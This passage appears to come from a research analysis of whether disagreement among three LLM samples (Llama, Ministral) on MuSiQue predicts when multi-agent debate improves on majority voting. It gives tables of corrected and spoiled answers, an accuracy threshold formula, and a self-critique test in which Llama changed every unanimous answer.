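where $p_a$ is the share of the three samples that gave answer $a$. Entropy is 0 if all three agree, about 0.92 if two agree, and about 1.58 if all differ. The best simple rule was to debate only when all three differed. On MuSiQue, this beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant. It captured only 11% and 19% of what a perfect choice between voting and debating would have gained.

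The study concludes that disagreement shows where debate is safe, because debates rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one when all three samples differed. But votes on those questions were rarely right in the first place. Taking that into account changes the picture:

| Three samples | Llama: wrong votes corrected | Llama: right votes spoiled | Ministral: wrong votes corrected | Ministral: right votes spoiled |
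|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 17 of 61 | 18 of 66 | 5 of 26 | 8 of 72 |
| Two agree | 14 of 56 | 17 of 43 | 8 of 52 | 16 of 57 |
| All differ | 16 of 62 | 2 of 12 | 14 of 75 | 9 of 18 |

Llama's debates corrected about a quarter of the wrong votes regardless of how much the samples disagreed, and Ministral's corrected between 15% and 19%. When all three samples differed, Ministral's debates changed half of the right votes to wrong ones, and debate was "safe" in those cases mainly because few votes were right beforehand.

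Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula for the accuracy above which discussion does harm, $a/(a+b)$, also applies here. Llama's debates corrected 26% of wrong votes ($a$) and turned 31% of right ones wrong ($b$), so they raised accuracy only where the vote was right less than 46% of the time. For Ministral, the threshold was 44%. A system that usually answers correctly has few questions below the threshold, unless its debates are much better at preserving right answers.

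Disagreement between samples also misses many of the cases where debate helps. In 31 of the 47 cases where debate corrected Llama's vote, at least two of the samples had agreed on an answer, and in 17 all three had. In a test meant to find such cases, Llama had to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change it. It changed its answer in all 127 cases, including the 66 where it had been right, so the test could not distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The prompt may have biased Llama towards changing.

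iMAD also makes a model argue against itself, but it looks at how the model writes the argument instead of relying on its decision. That may be why it worked better, or the stronger model may have made the difference. Running iMAD's classifier on Llama's 127 unanimous answers would help to separate the two explanations.
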